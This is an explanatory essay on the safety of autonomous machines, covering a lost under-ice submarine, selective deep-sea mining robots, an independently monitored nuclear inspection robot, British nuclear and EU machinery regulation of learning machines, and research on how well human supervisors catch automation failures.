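Brito and Griffiths reported a risk of about 5% for each of the two remaining dives, and 9% for both together. Those figures match the middle row. But Brito and Griffiths describe the dives as covering about 100 kilometres under the ice, and Autosub3 travelled a total of 157 kilometres on one dive and 167 on the other, which is closer to the last row. On that basis, the risk for the two dives together was about 15%. The director approved the dives based on the lower figure, and the vehicle came back both times, which was likely at either level of risk.

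The experts' disagreement matters more than this arithmetic. Their estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf, averaged over all the faults, ranged from 7% to 39%. The curve also describes a particular machine. If engineers gave the submarine new software that let it choose its own route, some of the recorded faults would no longer be relevant, and the data would not yet include any faults the software introduced.

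### Ran II

The University of Gothenburg has ordered a replacement, Ran II, with delivery expected in the winter of 2026/27. Insurance money and donations paid for it. Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* (2026) reports that icebreaker expeditions to Antarctica are due in 2028 and 2030, as part of a six-year project on why ice shelves weaken and collapse.

Kongsberg's *New HUGIN for the University of Gothenburg to Replace “Ran”* promises improved navigation and better emergency decision support. "Emergency decision support" could mean anything from quicker detection of faults to some freedom for the vehicle to choose another way out. Both upgrades address known weaknesses of under-ice vehicles. But engineers normally fix the fault that caused an accident, and here they have had to guess what it was.

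Ran cost 38 million Swedish kronor, and about a tenth of that would be a lot to risk on a single dive if nothing else were at stake. Wåhlin had always considered such a loss "a likely end for Ran" and preferred it to leaving the vehicle in a garage. The university could reasonably accept that risk because, apart from the wreck left in the cavity, the loss fell on the people who had taken the risk and on their insurer and funders.

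### When the seabed bears the damage

Deep-sea mining machines would work in similar darkness, but their mistakes would mostly damage their surroundings rather than the machines themselves. Companies want to collect nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal-rich rock that lie on the floor of the Pacific, 4 to 6 kilometres down. Nodules grow a few millimetres in a million years. Sponges and corals live on them, and worms and other small animals live in the mud around them.

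The best-known recent trial, in 2022, used a tracked collector connected to a ship by cable. It picked up the nodules along with the top layer of mud. Biologists who sampled its tracks reported in 2025 that the tracks held 37% fewer small animals than before the trial. Tracks left by a test machine in 1979 were still visible when scientists returned in 2023, although some animals had come back.

The American company Impossible Metals has designed more selective robots, which are meant to hover above the seabed without a cable, pick up nodules one at a time and leave any on which their cameras detect life. By 2025 it had tested prototypes but had not mined commercially. That year it asked the US government to offer mining leases off American Samoa.

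Picking nodules this way requires the machine to decide, since nobody could examine each one for a whole fleet of robots. Signal delay is a weaker reason for autonomy here than it was for Ran, because a ship can float directly above a collector and run a cable down to it. The main argument for the selective robot is that it might do less harm than a tracked collector, though the harm would have to be much smaller to persuade someone who thinks the nodules should stay where they are.

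The software's errors would also be hard to notice. Suppose a fleet inspects a million nodules, 100,000 of them with visible animals, and the software recognises 95% of those. The robots would take the other 5,000 inhabited nodules and still return on time and undamaged. Even perfect recognition would not protect animals that are too small for the cameras to detect or hidden in the mud. Taking an empty nodule also removes a place where something could have settled, and stopping the machine after a mistake does not put the nodule back.

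The software needs a threshold for how sure it must be that a nodule is inhabited before leaving it alone. With a higher threshold, the robots collect more metal and kill more animals. A mining company has the same reason to raise the threshold as a coal mine has to raise its methane limit. The risk to its own workers might restrain the coal mine, but raising the nodule threshold poses no such risk. A regulator could set the threshold and inspect a random sample of the images and the collected nodules, if the robots keep the images and the company cannot choose which ones to hand over.

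## A nuclear inspection robot watched by a separate safety system

A robot on a nuclear site can usually stop and wait for help, unlike the submarine Ran under the ice. But a person may then have to enter a radioactive area to fetch it, which the robot was meant to prevent. Engineers at the University of Manchester have built an inspection robot in which a second, much simpler program, called an independent safety monitor, can overrule the navigation software and stop the wheels. The monitor could allow a site to use navigation software that nobody can fully verify.

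### When someone has to fetch the robot

Britain plans to dismantle 17 old nuclear sites. One of them, Sellafield in north-west England, accounts for about 85% of the country's nuclear waste (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025, *Safe-ROS*). The buildings have to be inspected, but radiation, contamination and weak structures there can harm people.

Robots sometimes fail in such places. In October 2011 a robot called Quince lost its cable connection inside a damaged reactor building at Fukushima in Japan, and its operators had to abandon it there. If a site can't leave a failed robot in place, a worker has to go in. If the dose rate where the robot stopped is 60 millisieverts an hour, a worker who spends ten minutes there attaching a rope receives 10 millisieverts, half of what British law normally allows a radiation worker in a year.

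*Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) describes two workshops with site operators, robot developers and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. Participants recognised that a person may have to go back into the hazardous area if a robot fails. They also noted that someone has to transport, clean and maintain even a working robot, so a safety assessment has to cover more than the room the robot inspects.

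A badly chosen safety rule can make recovery harder. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models an inspection vehicle that stops in place if the radiation dose passes a critical threshold, then waits for recovery or manual retrieval. If the vehicle has just driven into a hot spot, this rule leaves it where a worker would least want to collect it. Backing out the way it came would often be better, as long as its electronics still worked.

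### How Safe-ROS divides the work

Benjumea and colleagues used a Scout Mini, a small commercial robot with four-wheel drive. Its navigation software runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of tools that lets separate programs on a robot exchange messages. Many ROS packages lack formal verification, and the navigation methods rely on probabilities, so they sometimes produce unsafe movements. Safe-ROS adds a safety program outside ROS, written in a different language.

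1. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects, and software reduces its three-dimensional picture to a flat slice.
2. The navigation software matches the slice to a stored map to estimate where the robot is. It then plans a path to the next inspection point and issues a speed command.
3. The safety program reads the same slice and picks out the shortest distance.
4. If that distance is less than 5 centimetres, the safety program sends a stop signal.
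5. A third program, the interceptor, receives every speed command before the wheels do. It normally passes commands on unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with a speed of zero.
6. When the stop signals cease, the interceptor lets commands through again.

The safety program has a single rule and can only stop the robot, not steer it, reverse it or choose another route. This makes the program small enough to check exhaustively.

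One weakness of this arrangement is that the interceptor lets the robot move unless it receives a stop signal. If the safety program crashes, it sends no stop signal, and the robot keeps driving whether or not the way is clear. A safer interceptor would let the robot move only while it was receiving a steady "all clear" signal.

### What the engineers proved

Formal verification uses mathematics, or an exhaustive search by computer, to show that a program has a certain property in every case. A test covers only the cases that someone has tried. Benjumea and colleagues took one safety requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, and translated it into logic:

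$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{too close} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{stopped})$$

**G** means "at all times" and **F** means "eventually". A tool called a model checker then explored every possible run of the safety program and confirmed that the property holds.

The proof is weaker than the requirement because it replaces "immediately" with "eventually". The model checker could not handle explicit time limits, so a program that stopped the robot an hour later would also pass. The proof also covers only what the program records. The program records "stopped" as soon as it sends the stop signal, so the proof would still hold if the brakes failed and the robot kept rolling.

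A second proof shows that the interceptor lets only zero-speed commands through after a stop signal and otherwise passes commands unchanged. The engineers proved this for a simplified model, not for the code that runs on the robot. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, whereas Benjumea and colleagues describe the real interceptor as resuming when no new stop signals arrive. The proof therefore does not establish when the robot may start moving again, which was a dangerous moment for the driverless mine trucks.

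Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply mainly to the safety program's internal decisions and do not account for sensor errors, message delays or faults in the motors. They present the work as a proof of concept.

### What happened in the tests

The engineers first ran the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. It often came too close to walls and objects, and the safety program stopped it. The engineers then adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot's paths out of unsafe areas, but the safety program still had to intervene several times.

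In a laboratory, the real robot drove among cones and barrels. The engineers moved some of these from their mapped positions beforehand and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. This result is encouraging, but it does not show how often the robot might fail to detect an obstacle. Benjumea and colleagues do not say how many runs they made or how far the robot travelled after the stop signal.

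The simulation is the better evidence that the navigation software needed a monitor, because the software kept making the same kind of mistake after people had tried to correct it. Neither test included radiation, which can damage electronics, or deliberate faults in the scanner.

### A monitor that looks ahead

A fixed distance of 5 centimetres is enough only for a slow robot. A robot needs a stopping distance of

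$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the rate at which they slow it. At 1 metre a second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, it travels 0.5 metres before the brakes act and another 0.5 while braking, or 1 metre in all. With these illustrative figures, the 5-centimetre rule would work only below about 9 centimetres a second. At 1 metre a second the robot would hit the wall before it had begun to brake.

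A better monitor checks each command before the robot carries it out. It needs a definition of the operating envelope, the range of conditions and settings within which the machine is safe. It repeats the following steps several times a second.

1. Measure the machine's position and speed, and the distance to any obstacle.
2. Take the command that the main controller proposes.
3. Predict the machine's position and speed if it follows that command until the next check.
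4. Work out whether it could still stop from there without leaving the operating envelope.
5. If it could, allow the command.
6. If it could not, ignore the command and switch to a simple, verified controller that brings the machine to a safe state.
7. Return control to the main controller only when a separate check confirms that it is safe to do so.

Take the same robot, with a check every 0.2 seconds and a wall ahead:

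| Distance to wall now | Proposed command | Distance at next check | Distance needed to stop | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Stay at 1 m/s | 1.30 m | 1.00 m | Allow |
| 1.5 m | Speed up to 1.2 m/s | 1.28 m | 1.32 m | Brake |
| 1.1 m | Stay at 1 m/s | 0.90 m | 1.00 m | Brake |

In the last case the robot brakes while it still has 1.1 metres left, so it stops 10 centimetres from the wall. The robot will always have enough room to stop if it starts with enough and the monitor allows only commands that leave enough at the next check. This is true however bad the main controller's commands are, provided the measurements and the figures for delay and braking are correct.

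### What the separation gains

Only the monitor needs a proof, and it is small and stays the same, so the main controller can change without anyone having to prove again that the robot will avoid walls. This matters most for software that learns. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, explains that new training data can change such software's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the update, so each new version needs extensive retesting.

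The monitor does not ensure that the main controller does its job well. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe if every output within its limits were harmless. A site still has to show that the robot completes its inspections and that a conventional machine would not do better.

Such a monitor can also supervise only machines of limited complexity. For a wheeled robot, it only has to predict the robot's movement over the next fraction of a second and a stop in a straight line. Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the safe sequences of actions for a fully autonomous system that affects several connected systems. Without that list, a monitor could respond only after the system had entered an unsafe state, which may be too late.

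### How the protection can fail

In Safe-ROS, the navigation software and the safety program share a laser scanner and a computer. Neither program can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses or that lies outside the slice it supplies. This is the same weakness as in DART's collision avoidance and the coal cutter's power cut. Benjumea and colleagues shared the hardware because of limited resources, and say a final version should have separate computers and additional sensors. ONR's general guidance for nuclear equipment covers using spare components, using components of different types and physically separating them, so that one cause cannot disable them all.

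Someone may also define the operating envelope wrongly. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, it needs 1.5 metres to stop from 1 metre a second, not 1 metre. Even on a dry floor, the robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to brake when they were still 3.1 metres apart. A monitor designed for walls would brake much too late, even if it provably followed its rule.

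Stopping may not be safe either, because a robot that stops beside a strong radiation source or in an escape route creates a new hazard. Benjumea and colleagues suggest that the safety system could store its own route and guide the robot back to a door. That would make recovery easier, but the safety system would have to track the robot's position and steer it past obstacles, which would make it more like the complex software it supervises.

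The last problem is that the monitor may stop the robot too often. A monitor that checks five times a second makes 144,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly brakes on one check in 10,000, it stops the robot about 14 times a shift. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, warn that frequent activation wears out the safety device and encourages operators to ignore or disable it. Adelard raises a similar concern about false alarms. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces unnecessary stops but increases the chance of a collision, so engineers would do better to improve the navigation software first, as the Manchester team did in simulation.

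### The safety case a British site would need

Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from ONR, and the licence requires an adequate safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe at each stage of its life. The operator must show that it has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The law mostly sets goals and leaves the operator to choose how to meet them. It does not forbid autonomous robots, but it does not specify what evidence would be enough to approve one.

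The amount of evidence the operator needs depends on what could go wrong. ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) distinguishes safety functions, such as keeping radioactive material contained, from the equipment that performs them. The operator first ranks each function by its importance, then ranks the equipment by how confident the operator must be that it will work. British sites commonly use categories A to C for functions and classes 1 to 3 for equipment, with A and 1 the most demanding. The class determines the standards for designing, building, testing and maintaining the equipment.

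For an inspection robot, the safety function might be to avoid hitting waste containers. If a collision could only dent a container, equipment of a lower safety class might be enough. If it could split one open, the scanner, safety program and brakes would all need a higher class, and Safe-ROS in its present form would be hard to justify because its operating system is not certified for safety. ONR's guide also cites a European requirement that failure of lower-class equipment must not cause higher-class equipment to fail. A fault in the navigation software could break this requirement by slowing or crashing a safety program on the same computer.

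Anderson and Dennis wrote an example safety case for an imaginary robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. They considered hazards such as propeller splash, a hydrogen explosion and a boat that nobody could retrieve, but worked through only collisions. They assumed a collision would expose a person to less than 2 millisieverts, and proposed two ways to prevent collisions.

A ring of whiskers surrounds the inspection boat. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The device is crude but has so few parts that engineers can predict how it will behave and estimate how often it will fail. A second safeguard, a rule-based program, steers the boat away from obstacles. It acts if either an image classifier or a separate distance sensor detects one, which reduces missed obstacles but adds false alarms. If the program takes too long, a timer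 can stop the boat.

Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that a site could already use the whiskers, but thought the steering program needed better tools first. Benjumea and colleagues admit that a hardware cut-off could do what their present safety program does. Their software will be worth the extra effort only if it can do something a cut-off cannot, such as bringing the robot back to the door.

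The example safety case also assumes that an earlier study has shown an autonomous robot to be necessary, which a real site would have to show for itself. Signal delay isn't a problem when the operator can sit in the next building, though thick concrete can block radio and a cable can snag. With a reliable link, a remotely driven robot with whiskers would keep workers out of danger just as well and be much easier to justify.

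### What was still missing in 2026

In 2020, Luckcuck and Farrell reported that ONR had no guidance specific to autonomous systems and that there was no standard good practice for building robots that engineers could thoroughly verify. They were drafting guidelines with ONR. In 2024, ONR said that its rules were "technology neutral" and that AI was subject to the same principles as any other technology.

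ONR and companies from the industry then tried out those principles over seven months to March 2026, drawing up mock safety arguments for two uses of AI, interpreting X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that they found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing rules. But neither involved a robot that finds its own way around a building, and both used software that stops learning before it enters service. ONR also says that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector is still emerging and that few installations use AI in operation, particularly for safety-related functions.

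Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) recommends that the industry start with systems that control only a few things, such as a single valve, before attempting full autonomy. It also calls for research into what safety monitors for autonomous systems need to do. In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still listed how to provide acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

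Engineers have made some progress on the monitors. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), published in November, describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor runs the same definitions that its engineers proved correct. In Safe-ROS, the proof of the interceptor covered a separate model, so the running code could contain a mistake that the model did not. The newer method removes that source of error, but a monitor built this way would still need accurate sensors and a correct envelope.

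Robots that keep learning in service remain the hardest to approve. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in their behaviour would be safe, and would limit these robots to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable. An independent monitor could keep the risk of collision tolerable however the robot behaves, but a safety case has to cover every significant hazard, including a breakdown where nobody can safely retrieve the robot.

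## European law on machines whose behaviour evolves

Under British nuclear law, the operator of each site must argue that its robots are safe. For most machines sold in the European Union, the manufacturer must do this before the sale. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a new law covering machines from portable chainsaws to driverless quarry trucks, sets out what the manufacturer of a learning machine must show. Unlike Western Australia's code of practice for driverless mines, the regulation is itself legally binding.

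The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The originally published text gave 14 January, and IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, lists the corrected dates. An amendment in July 2026 changed how the law treats AI but did not change the starting date, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms.

A manufacturer must ensure that a machine meets a long list of essential health and safety requirements, declare that it does and attach the CE mark. The requirements set goals but leave the engineering to the manufacturer. Manufacturers can choose to follow harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents from European standards bodies. The authorities then presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the lawmakers avoided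 the terms "smart robot" and "AI". They referred to autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour that develops through machine learning. They did not define "self-evolving behaviour" exactly, and lawyers and engineers now disagree about what it includes.

### What the manufacturer has to build in

A manufacturer must assess hazards that could arise after a machine is sold from "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". If a truck can learn to take corners faster, for example, its manufacturer must consider the speeds it might reach after a year in a quarry as well as its speeds on delivery. But this duty covers only hazards that were foreseeable when the truck went on sale, and the sceptic objects that designers cannot foresee everything. Other requirements partly fill this gap because they apply to the outcome, whatever its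 cause. For instance, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

The manufacturer must also fix the limits of the machine's safety functions in advance. A safety function protects people, and its failure could increase a risk. One example is the power cut at 2.0% methane in the simulated coal mine. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. So a coal cutter could learn to vary its speed, but not to raise the methane level at which the power goes off. A self-evolving machine must also not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", a restriction similar to Perseverance's keep-in zones.

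The parameters of any machine, learning or not, must not change "in an uncontrolled way" where that could be dangerous. The X-15's gain changer would probably have failed this requirement if the law had covered aircraft, because it left the pitch gain far too high as the air thickened.

Software that performs a safety function in a self-evolving machine must record data on its safety decisions, and this data must be kept available for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must be kept for five years. Both records serve only to show compliance when a national authority asks, so an injured worker cannot demand them under this law. The EU's new product liability directive offers more help because, according to *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), a manufacturer facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence and is liable for defective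 software even if it was not at fault. This narrows the responsibility gap Matthias described but may not close it, because Matthias also argued that a learning machine's errors no longer count as defects.

The regulation requires that it be "possible at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays safe. DART, which had no command link, could not have met this requirement. The regulation does not specify who must be able to make the correction, how quickly or from where. A court could read the requirement strictly and rule out any machine that works out of contact, or it might accept a stop button and a software update as sufficient.

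Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck, needs supervision too. Launer and Karrasch summarise the rule as requiring a permanent monitoring function, for example remote control, and safety functions that work without the operator's involvement. The truck must therefore be able to stop for a pedestrian whom nobody in the control room has noticed. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is hard to do when the operator oversees a fleet that seldom goes wrong.

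Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators what it is about to do and why. The driver of the water cart that a driverless truck hit in 2014 lacked this information. But the driver was not operating the truck, so it is unclear whether the requirement would cover someone in that position.

### Which machines an outside body must assess

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For some they need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. The European Parliament lists six categories for which this is compulsory. Four are mechanical: removable transmission devices, the guards for them, vehicle servicing lifts, and cartridge-operated tools such as nail guns. The other two are

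- safety components, including software sold separately, with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions";
- machines with such a system built in, although the notified body assesses only that system.

A machine that learns to dig faster does not need an outside assessment unless the learning software also protects people. The European Union justified the two categories by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of such systems.

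A further 19 categories include chainsaws, metal presses and devices that detect people. Manufacturers can certify these products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). If those standards are late, manufacturers have no legal way to avoid using a notified body, as officials explained at the Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The 19 categories include the hydraulic supports that hold up the roof over a coal cutter, but not the cutter itself or driverless trucks.

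EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists type-examination among the available procedures. The notified body examines a design, and the manufacturer then makes sure that every copy matches it. This works well for a chainsaw, but two learning controllers that leave the factory identical may behave differently after a month in different quarries. The assessment would therefore also have to cover how they learn and what limits constrain them.

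### Does a frozen network count?

Most machine-learning software in use today learns only before delivery. For example, engineers train a neural network on thousands of pictures, then fix its internal numbers and install it. Launer and Karrasch, who are lawyers, think that such a system has no self-evolving behaviour because it no longer develops after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks it does, because the unpredictability comes from the way the network acquired its behaviour, whether or not it is still learning. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it stands to gain if more systems need assessment.

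Both sides can cite the regulation's preamble. The European Union wrote there that outside assessment is not compulsory for software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed to carry out only set automatic tasks. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules, so it meets only the first condition. The worries about opacity and dependence on data also fully apply to it.

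However, the two categories require both machine learning and self-evolving behaviour, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second condition would add nothing. The lawyers' reading of the words is therefore more convincing, but Intertek has the better argument about risk, because a network that has stopped learning is still dangerous if it fails to recognise a person in a raincoat.

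The Commission has not settled the matter. On 5 November 2026, its expert group approved four chapters of an official guide, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November, the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval and the notes on autonomous mobile machinery were unfinished. The official guide will not be binding even when complete. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and it cannot do so until someone brings a case.

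### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in every kind of product. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of certain products, including machines, that an outside body must assess. Manufacturers would have had to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems as well as the Machinery Regulation.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap on 27 July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and should cover matters such as human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after the sale. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act, but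 Launer and Karrasch reported in May 2026 that these were also still under negotiation. So for up to 18 months from January 2027, a learning safety system may have to meet only the machinery requirements already described.

A frozen network is clearly AI under the AI Act, because the Act's definition does not require a system to learn after deployment. But the new requirements will apply only to high-risk AI, and whether a system is high-risk depends on whether outside assessment is compulsory. If frozen networks do not count as self-evolving, many of them will probably be exempt from both outside assessment and the new requirements.

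### Three machines under the rules

A coal cutter that slows by a fixed formula as methane rises does not learn, so its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body. The manufacturer still has to show that a hardware fault creates no hazard, which would be difficult if one methane meter fed both the speed rule and the power cut. It must also prevent anyone from changing the methane limit for the power cut to a dangerous value. Separate EU law covers the risk that the machine ignites the gas.

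If a company separately sells a frozen neural network that detects people and stops a truck, the detector falls among the 19 categories even if it does not count as self-evolving. In August 2026 EUROGIP reported that no machinery standards for AI were available yet, so for now the company would need a notified body either way. The dispute over whether frozen networks count as self-evolving matters more if the truck's manufacturer builds its own such network into the truck. A notified body must assess the network if it counts as self-evolving. Otherwise the manufacturer can certify it alone, and the network need not keep a year's record of its safety decisions.

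The manufacturer's original risk assessment should cover any planned update, such as a new version of the network retrained on more pictures. If a quarry owner retrains the network in a way the manufacturer did not plan for, and this creates a hazard that calls for new protective devices, the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the change assessed.

The last example is a truck whose controller keeps learning on site how fast to take each stretch of road. If a separate, fixed device limits the truck to 20 km/h, and that speed is safe in all the truck's working conditions, the learning controller affects only output. No notified body has to assess it, though it must still meet the requirements on movement space and correction. But if 20 km/h is safe only on a dry road, and the truck relies on the learning controller to slow it down in the rain, a failure of the controller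 would put people in more danger. The controller therefore performs a safety function, and a notified body must assess it.

A manufacturer can thus avoid the outside assessment by leaving the protection to a simple separate device, as the Manchester engineers did with their nuclear robot. This gives manufacturers a useful incentive to keep protection separate, but it also tempts them to describe a learning controller as only an efficiency feature, and they are the first to judge whether it is one.

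### Machinery at nuclear sites

The regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations only where compliance "may undermine the nuclear safety of that installation", so Mahler's statement that robots in nuclear facilities fall outside the law is too broad. An ordinary inspection robot at a French power station would normally have to comply. A hoist carrying spent fuel might be exempt if a compulsory stop could leave the fuel where it would overheat. Sellafield's robots are outside the law because the site is in England, and within the United Kingdom EU machinery law applies only in Northern Ireland. The Northern Ireland Assembly has published a note on the 2026 amendment.

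### Too heavy or too weak

About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and industry groups say the new rules are too demanding for them. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects that outside assessments may cost more for manufacturers, although manufacturers can still assess lower-risk products themselves. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) calls for delaying the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, when a separate law on connected products takes effect, so that companies do not have to comply in two rounds. In April the Commission foresaw no delay.

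PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports that Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machinery association, complained of "burdensome double regulation" of AI in machines. The July amendment addressed much of that complaint, but it could not supply the missing standards. The Commission had requested them in January 2025 and wanted the most urgent within a year. Without them, a manufacturer has no agreed way to show that a learned detector is good enough, and may keep using an older sensor that misses more people. In April 2025 a representative of the standards bodies told the Commission's expert group that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. The lack of standards therefore affects few companies at present, but it may discourage others from trying such systems.

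Those who find the rules too weak can point to the difficulty of setting requirements for a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, which KANBrief's *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* (2021) raised. The regulation deals with this mainly by limiting the risk assessment to what the manufacturer could foresee. It also contains an escape clause, under which a machine need only come as close as possible to a requirement's objectives if the state of the art makes them unattainable.

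A more serious weakness is that whether safety software must be assessed depends so heavily on whether it uses machine learning. DART's gain was a fixed number, and the intersection that existed only on a mine's digital map was a planning error. Neither involved machine learning, so neither would have fallen into the two learning categories even if the law had covered them. Hand-written software can also be too complex for its programmers to predict, yet a manufacturer can certify a driverless truck without outside assessment if the truck has no learned safety function.

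The Commission can add categories to the list or remove them, and a contractor is analysing accident data from the member states to help it decide. The national figures are inconsistent and lack detail. Industry representatives have also asked for the cause of each accident, particularly whether the machine was at fault.

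## Whether a human supervisor catches the machine's mistakes

European law requires supervision of driverless trucks, and people who argue against self-adjusting machines make an exception where a person can step in. Both positions depend on that person noticing a mistake in time and knowing what to do about it. Psychologists have doubted for more than forty years that people will do this, and experiments partly support their doubts.

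### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which often includes dealing with faults. This is the hardest part of the job, and they no longer do the easier work that gave them practice for it.

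Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. Because this operator takes over when something is already wrong, they cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

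The supervisor also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to respond suddenly to an alarm has no time to do this.

Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A good automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

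Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable plants may need the most training, because they get the least practice. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could deal with failures that take a few seconds, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. This is a problem for sceptics who would accept a dangerous machine as long as it had a supervisor, since supervision does not make a machine acceptable if it can fail that quickly.

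Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but later research supports its main point. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over when it fails. People can still be useful, however. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, for tending to treat variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of their usual solutions would work without it.

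### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simplified flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and when the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to spot it. For one group, the software always missed the same number, either two or seven. For the other group, the number alternated between two and seven every ten minutes.

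After 40 minutes, the group whose software varied in reliability was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. The group whose software was consistent had a rate that stayed low, whether the software missed two malfunctions or seven. Consistent performance seems to have made people less attentive, even when that performance was poor. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but never caught up with the first.

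In a 1993 article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh added that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. Busy people therefore miss faults partly because they attend to work that more visibly needs them, and an employer who gives a supervisor other duties should expect more missed faults. But the software in the 1992 experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, whereas a mine truck may go for weeks without a serious error. The experiment cannot show how well even a dedicated supervisor would watch for an error that rare.

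A failure may not keep people wary for long. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) reports a driving experiment in which trust fell when the automation failed but was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended.

### Supervising from a distance

Remote supervisors have to judge a machine's surroundings from a screen. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot ran into trouble that the researchers had planned, and the supervisor could help once by marking a point for it to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared the ground the robot covered with what it would have covered alone.

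Help from the 11 novices made no significant difference to the robot's coverage, while help from the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts improved it overall. The novices tended to step in early, when the robot might still have freed itself, and in one tunnel they often directed it into a narrow passage where it had trouble. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, slightly above the experts' 6.8, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings.

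In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its planned mistake there was to return through a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, new one. The robot kept moving, so nothing looked wrong, and only a few participants noticed. A supervisor can easily see that a robot is stuck, but has to understand the task to see that a moving robot is going the wrong way.

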